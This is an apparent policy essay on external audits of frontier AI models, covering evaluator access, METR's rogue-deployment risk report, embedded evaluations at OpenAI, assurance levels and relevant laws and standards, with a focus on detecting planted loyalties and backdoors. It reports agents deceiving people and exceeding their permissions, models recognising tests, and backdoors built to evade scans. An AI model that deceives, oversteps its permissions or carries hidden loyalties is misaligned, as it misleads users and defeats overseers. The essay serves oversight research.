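Wider access gives more people a chance to steal or leak something valuable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews these risks and ways to reduce them. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who learns how the safety filters work could help attackers get round them. A dishonest evaluator could use a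 version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

| Objection | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Auditors could copy the model. | They run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises. |
| Auditors could leak confidential documents. | They sign confidentiality agreements and read the documents in a secure room, and the company logs every file they open. |
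| Auditors could see more than they need. | The company gives them temporary accounts that cover only their task, and divides sensitive work among several people. |
| Supervising auditors takes too much staff time. | The company appoints one person to coordinate the audit and uses standard terms instead of negotiating each contract. |

Most of these remedies come from other industries. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Charnock and colleagues, however, warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

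Some of the technical remedies are not ready. An interface that lets auditors run any white-box test might also let them reconstruct the model's weights from the results. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where two parties can run a test without seeing each other's secrets, still need to become faster and easier to use with large models.

Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near misses. These incidents are a reason to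 keep a developer's secrets on its own premises and have auditors work there.

### The companies' case for deciding how much to show

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". In its account, a developer's internal teams assess risks first, and outsiders can then confirm the results, contribute independent methods or supply missing expertise. Developers may choose when and how deeply to involve them, depending on the model, its intended use, the risks and the assessor's qualifications.

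Developers have practical reasons for this approach. They know which version of a model is worth testing, and a badly timed assessment can occupy scarce staff without producing useful results. OpenAI says it has used outsiders in three ways since it launched GPT-4. Some evaluate abilities and risks in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and scheming. Others review the company's testing methods, and subject experts try the model on real tasks from their fields.

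The case for internal audits is much weaker for hidden corruption. Developers have good reason to check whether a model could help build a weapon, and they know roughly where to look. But a developer that has planted a loyalty in its own model can direct the auditors elsewhere. An honest developer may not know that anything is wrong, and the person who decides what the auditors see could be the one who planted the fault.

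Time also limits what outsiders can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator can run prepared tests in that time, but can hardly design new ones in response to a suspicious result.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

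Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It assessed each company as a whole rather than individual models, and designed a process it could repeat periodically.

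METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means** covered what the agents were able to do. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, along with the companies' information about how they used agents. Agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
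- **Motive** covered whether agents would attempt something harmful. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and collected incidents instead, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something extreme to gain long-term power.
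- **Opportunity** covered whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the models improved. In October 2026 it also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its own agents.

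Companies reported some of the incidents privately, and an outsider with black-box access could not have collected these. The others came from public reports and from cheating in METR's own tests. The evidence also included the companies' own statements, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look easy to follow.

METR is unusually frank about the compromises it made. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed its participation, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could also remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these removals only when it judged the missing material highly relevant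 to its conclusions about risk. To maintain good relations, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about what was relevant.

### What METR would have needed to find a planted loyalty

METR's report is about misalignment, in which a model develops bad behaviour that nobody intended. METR did not look for secret loyalties, so its reassuring findings do not apply to them. A model that quietly favours one company in its advice does not need to escape anyone's control, and it may never cheat on a hard programming task.

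To search for a loyalty, METR would have needed different evidence: the training data and scoring instructions, records of who had added or changed them, and saved copies of each model from different stages. It would also have needed a list of possible beneficiaries, including the company's executives and investors, so that it could run matched controls with their names. It would have had to check that the models it received were the ones in use, and to interview staff without managers deciding who could speak.

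Even this might not have been enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. In AuditBench, for example, a tool often gave the investigator the right clue, but the investigator failed to use it. Auditors with complete training records still need a method of searching them and a measured detection rate for that method before a clean result means much.

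### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditors can use | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of the model, raw reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any deliberate concealment |
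| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, interviews across several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
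| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, physical checks on computer chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and can conclude little about the company beyond the audited system. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-3, auditors can examine all the company's activities. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties.

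They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. METR's risk report falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since METR examined whole companies but relied partly on what they told it.

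Auditors begin to account for deliberate deception by the company at AAL-3, and only AAL-4 is designed to withstand a determined attempt, so neither recommended level offers much protection against a loyalty planted by the company's leaders. Suppose the developer of the purchasing assistant fine-tuned it on 100,000 conversations, 500 of which covertly promote one manufacturer. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of these, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. If the person who planted them chooses the sample, it may well contain none, and AAL-2 auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

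An AAL-2 audit is more promising when an outsider or a junior employee has poisoned the data without the company's knowledge, because the company then has good reason to help. At any level, though, the auditors have to recognise the conversations as suspicious. Even AAL-4 mainly guarantees that the records and models are genuine. It can't reveal a backdoor if the corrupted weights look the same as uncorrupted ones, as in the theorems of Bogdanov and colleagues.

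### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Under its recommendations, the assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models.

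OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's pilot programme on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord, as the company claims, but does not meet Altman's stronger promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

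Von Arx made the same criticism to NPR. Only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the internal messaging system, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An approved list seriously hinders an investigation of sabotage, because a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation.

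A dispute about scope followed within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The team was to examine training, testing and internal use. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that, at the start of December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced this scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

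OpenAI had at least agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms of METR's risk report, a company in a similar dispute could have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part.

Two of METR's reviews of a risk report by Anthropic show how quickly evaluators' access can change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The evaluators had much more to work from for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later.

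| Assessment | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could remove or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, and information on how companies used and monitored them | Any of its non-public information; it could also withdraw silently |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or the whole of it; Anthropic removed nothing |
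| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information, and all results about unreleased models |

The November review partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with the right to publish such a disagreement can be useful even if the company chose the subject of the audit.

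### Conditions for an independent audit

Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The letter sets five conditions:

1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control.
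2. Companies should admit several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove material only for specified reasons, such as security or privacy, and within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
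5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Transluce's pilot meets some of these conditions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce can take complaints to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full findings, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. But the ban on publishing results about unreleased models conflicts with the third condition, and the access falls well short of the fifth. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Screening for security problems and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a critic.

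The letter mentions AEF-1, an earlier standard from the same forum, as a step towards common rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot. AEF-1 also requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the relevant characteristics, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. An evaluator and a developer could agree to look for a secret loyalty with only black-box access, which experiments suggest is insufficient.

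### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to criticise a client, and other industries have had recurring problems when companies chose their own auditors. Professional rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Few companies build frontier AI, so a specialised auditor would struggle to stay below these limits. For example, an auditor with four clients that paid equal fees would get 25% of its income from each.

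Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest too, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

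METR's experience suggests that auditors can depend on AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. Donors fund METR, but it softened its report to stay on good terms with the companies because it could not do its work without their cooperation. A legal right of access would address this dependence more directly than a different source of funding. It would also help with a problem that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises: evaluations may achieve little if developers can ignore the findings.

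### Shared beliefs and government auditors

An auditor can be financially independent and still overlook some risks. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that people question both the field's independence and the state of its science. One criticism is that evaluators share an ideology in which the greatest danger is a powerful AI that escapes human control. A shared ideology would not make their findings false, but it might explain why METR looked for rogue deployments, Apollo for models that undermine their own alignment and Transluce for deceptive models, while none set out to look for a company that had corrupted its own model.

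The letter's second condition, that evaluators have different viewpoints, is a partial answer. The letter's signatories include both people who work on catastrophic risk and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Support for independent evaluation therefore comes from more than one school of thought, even if most of the evaluators now inside companies have similar interests.

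Governments could employ auditors who do not need the companies' goodwill. But a government can benefit from a secret loyalty, and its auditors then have little incentive to look for one. CAISI, an American agency, counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers. A Chinese agency would be unlikely to report the same result as a fault, and an American agency might be just as reluctant to search an American model for loyalty to the president. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 audits will need government involvement and may need representatives of several countries. Foreign auditors would have more reason to look for such a loyalty, but the government it benefits would have a strong reason to keep them out.

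## What laws, standards and pledges require

The evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 needed the companies' permission and largely chose their own methods. A law could give auditors a right of access, and a standard could specify what to test. How far existing rules do either depends on whether they require a test for hidden corruption, whether they require a check that the system's principles are good, who does the testing, and what method and pass mark apply.

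The table covers four kinds of rule:

- **Laws:** the EU's AI Act, with the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
- **US federal measures:** an executive order of June 2026, an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, and the rules on buying AI for government use.
- **A draft bill:** Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by two members of Congress.
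- **Technical documents:** guidance from the US standards institute NIST, two standards called ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which government AI institutes wrote together.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Test for hidden corruption? | Test of principles? | Who tests? | Method and pass mark |
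|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Partly: measures against data poisoning | Partly: bias and risks to fundamental rights | Mostly the developer | Developer sets thresholds; European standards unfinished |
| **EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models** (in force) | Not specifically | Not specifically | Developer, usually with outside evaluators for the most capable models | Tests must be valid and reproducible; developer sets acceptable risk |
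| **California SB 53** (in force) | No | No | Developer decides | Developer's own published framework |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No | No | Developer decides | Developer's own published framework |
| **US executive order** (voluntary) | No, only hacking ability | No | National Security Agency | Classified |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Not specifically | No | Developer, then an outside auditor | None |
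| **US purchasing rules** (federal contracts) | No, but they restrict hidden political slant | Partly: truthfulness and neutrality | Supplier provides documents, agency reviews them | No fixed test |
| **Great American AI Act** (draft) | Not specifically | No, only catastrophic risk | Licensed outside auditor, twice a year | Auditor proposes methods; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| **NIST guidance** (voluntary) | Describes attacks and defences | No | Any tester | No pass mark |
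| **ISO/IEC 42001** (voluntary) | No | Partly: impact assessment | Company, with an outside certifier | Covers the company's management |
| **AIUC-1** (voluntary) | Not specifically | No | Outside auditor | Repeated tests of AI agents |
| **International network's document** (voluntary) | No | No | Third-party evaluator | Good practice for benchmarks; no pass mark |

None of these rules requires anyone to search a model for a secret loyalty. Several come close, and they stop short for different reasons.

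### European duties, now and later

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its testing requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, and must protect the systems from manipulation by unauthorised third parties. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the corruption of ready-made models that a developer builds on.

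No other law in the table deals with hidden corruption as directly. But the words "where appropriate" give the developer considerable discretion, and the reference to unauthorised third parties does not cover a developer that plants a loyalty in its own system.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including lending, developers do this themselves. Outside bodies take part in the assessment of some biometric systems and of products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

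The bank with the rule against career breaks would also have to assess how its lending assistant might affect people's fundamental rights. An honest assessment could reveal that the assistant refuses women and men at different rates. The Act sets no maximum difference, so the bank could record the figure and keep the rule, unless another law forbade it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to begin. According to Cobalt, another law firm, the EU postponed the duties because the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were unfinished. Developers of lending and recruitment systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and developers of AI built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.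 These duties would probably not apply to the hospital's purchasing assistant, because the list of high-risk uses does not include buying equipment.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. A system whose hidden loyalty led it to trick hospitals into buying dangerous ventilators might break this ban, but the ban does not oblige anyone to check for hidden loyalties. From 2 December 2026, developers must also label AI-generated content in machine-readable form, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office and widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The wider legal basis could help auditors compare results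 for different groups.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

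The code's standard of evidence is fairly demanding. The international network notes that the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use, which a developer would struggle to show if its model recognises tests. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and secret loyalties are not among the four named risks. A loyalty that swayed millions of voters could count as harmful manipulation, but one that favoured a maker of infusion pumps probably would not.

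### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model, including how much they used outside evaluators. A catastrophe is defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

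The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. This is relevant to the risk that someone replaces a genuine model with a corrupted one. However, the law doesn't require anyone to inspect the weights, and a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law covers a hidden fault that causes moderate harm to many customers, such as one in a purchasing assistant that makes every hospital pay a little too much.

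State discrimination laws can cover the rules that ordinary systems apply, but the future of these laws is uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the US Department of Justice has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Great American AI Act would also temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The American testing framework that the public cannot read

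On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order in the table, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars using this process as a compulsory licence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days and that the White House dropped it after industry complaints.

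The administration announced in August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would start using the framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

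Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the request is urgent because new models are already going through the secret review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

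The order is public, and it limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities. Unless the secret framework goes further, a model could pass through the whole process without anyone searching it for a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's own conduct. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. No evidence of this is public, but the order alone is not enough to rule it out.

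In a joint letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, ask for the framework's standards, requirements and structure to be published. They accept that the government may withhold some parts for security.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add an independent check without publishing the test questions, although the centres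 would presumably still test only for hacking ability unless somebody widened their task.

### An outside auditor whom nobody has defined

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries the signatures of President Trump and of leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

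1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

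The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but readers can check the claim against the passage itself, which asks only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

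Even a well-qualified auditor would be limited by the scope of the task, which is to find out whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". If the controls test for dangerous chemistry knowledge and hacking attempts, the auditor can truthfully report that they work while the model contains a secret loyalty. Monitoring "alignment" might catch one, but the company decides whom the model should be aligned with. The board committee may be the most useful safeguard against corruption from inside the company, because auditors can report to it if they suspect an executive.

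### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

A July 2025 executive order and the budget office's December 2025 guidance require US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In effect, this bans developers from giving a model a political slant without disclosing it. A developer can instruct its model to favour certain political views if it publishes the instruction, but it cannot train the same preference into the model in secret. The ban does not cover commercial loyalties. It also depends on the developer's intention, and the tests of DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model's behaviour reveals little about that intention.

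The guidance relies mainly on documents. Suppliers provide an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers, and agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results. The guidance does not prescribe test questions or a limit on political slant. Such a limit would be hard to write, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that the same models could look left-leaning or right-leaning depending on who seemed to be asking.

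In a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that nobody can call a language model "accurate" as a whole, because many requests have no single correct answer. That is a good reason to reject one overall score for truthfulness, but an agency could still test a model on narrower sets of questions with known answers and learn whether its errors consistently favour one party or company.

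### A draft law with licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act goes furthest in giving auditors power. It is a discussion draft from June 2026 and is not binding, but it shows what American lawmakers are willing to consider. Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" twice a year. The auditors would get any unredacted records and access to staff and systems that they requested and reasonably needed. Their report would have to describe any important restriction the company placed on their work. Apollo and METR had no comparable legal right when they worked with AI companies in 2026.

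CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. The applicant would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, and CAISI's director would decide whether they were adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out to be unsafe.

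The pass mark is vague. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. An auditor might be able to estimate the risk of a cyberattack, but would find it very hard to add up the benefits of a general-purpose model and compare them with that risk. A very useful model could pass this test despite posing a considerable risk.

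The audits would also cover a limited range of harm. As in California, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must have caused it by helping with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The draft excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An auditor would therefore have reason to look for a loyalty that could lead a model to steal on a huge scale, but not for one that could lead it to favour a supplier or quietly promote a president.

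Two other provisions deal with corruption more directly. A developer that discovered an unauthorised modification of a model's weights would have 15 days to report it. CAISI would publish voluntary guidance on detecting and reducing data poisoning and similar attacks, especially those that a foreign competitor might exploit. The public might learn little from the audits, because the reports to CAISI would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The section that establishes CAISI would expire after three years, which could leave no one to run the licensing scheme.

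### Technical standards

Legislators often leave the details of testing to standards bodies and technical institutes. NIST has published a glossary by Vassilev and colleagues that classifies poisoning attacks and backdoors and reviews defences, such as cleaning the training data and reconstructing a trigger. NIST AI 800-2, first published as a draft in January 2026, explains how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. Neither document provides a procedure for establishing that a model is free of corruption.

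ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI systems. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities and a process for assessing risks and effects on people. The standard's list of controls also includes testing and records of where data came from, but the company chooses the tests and decides what counts as good enough. Because the certifier examines the company's management and does not search the model, the developer of the hospital's assistant could hold a valid certificate while the assistant contained a backdoor.

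AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, involves testing the product for failures such as leaked data, invented answers and successful attacks on the agent's safeguards. Desai describes a new service that combines it with SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Frequent retesting suits products that change often, but it does little to detect a backdoor with a rare trigger, such as one catalogue number, so an agent with such a backdoor could pass every quarter for years.

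UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institutes of nine countries and the European Union completed their network's first best-practice document in July 2026. The document advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, check that they have enough test items, imitate the conditions of real use and compare automated scores with human judgements. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. An auditor of the purchasing assistant would need to heed this warning, because a program can count how often a brand appears much more easily than it can judge whether the advice was slanted.

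The document states that it mainly covers tests of what models can do. It explicitly leaves out four things that a search for a secret loyalty needs: red-team exercises, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Do guidelines exist?

Some guidelines for testing AI systems do exist. An auditor who suspected that the hospital's assistant favoured one manufacturer could make a reasonable start with official documents. NIST's glossary would explain how somebody might have planted the fault. NIST AI 800-2 and the network's document would help the auditor choose a sample size, check the scoring and report the method.

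After that, the auditor would have to improvise. None of the rules and documents in the table specifies:

- how to choose the possible beneficiaries and conditions to test;
- what share of planted models a method must detect, and how many false alarms it may raise;
- what to do if the model recognises the test;
- when the auditor has searched enough to issue a clean result.

The gaps are different for flawed principles, because some kinds of decision already have a legal standard. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The city does not set a pass mark, but since 1978 US employment regulators have generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of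 unequal impact.

In the lending example, the result depends on the choice of measure. The bank's assistant approves 84% of women and 96% of men, a ratio of 0.875, so it would pass a four-fifths test if somebody applied it to lending. Yet it refuses women four times as often as men. Somebody still has to decide whether approvals or refusals matter more, and whether the bank has a good enough reason for the rule.

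A chatbot's written principles cover far more than selection decisions. The rules in the table contain no procedure for judging whether a model should comfort a user who has behaved badly, or how far it should defer to an absurd regulation. Researchers have developed tests of whether a model is consistent and whether it follows its own written principles, but no regulator in the table requires them.

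### Should anyone fix a standard now?

One argument for waiting is that the science is too immature. If a regulator had required every developer to use the best questioning techniques available, Lamerton and Roger's planted models would have passed unless the auditor already knew whom they served. If a method catches 5% of corrupted models and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the odds of corruption by only 5%. A customer who saw an official certificate would probably assume the odds had fallen much further, and might stop taking other precautions.

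People can also learn how to pass a fixed test. Developers may train their models on its questions, deliberately or by accident, and a saboteur can study its method. One scan of model weights worked on ordinary backdoors but failed on all the ones its own researchers built to evade it. The same problem arose in the car industry, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them.

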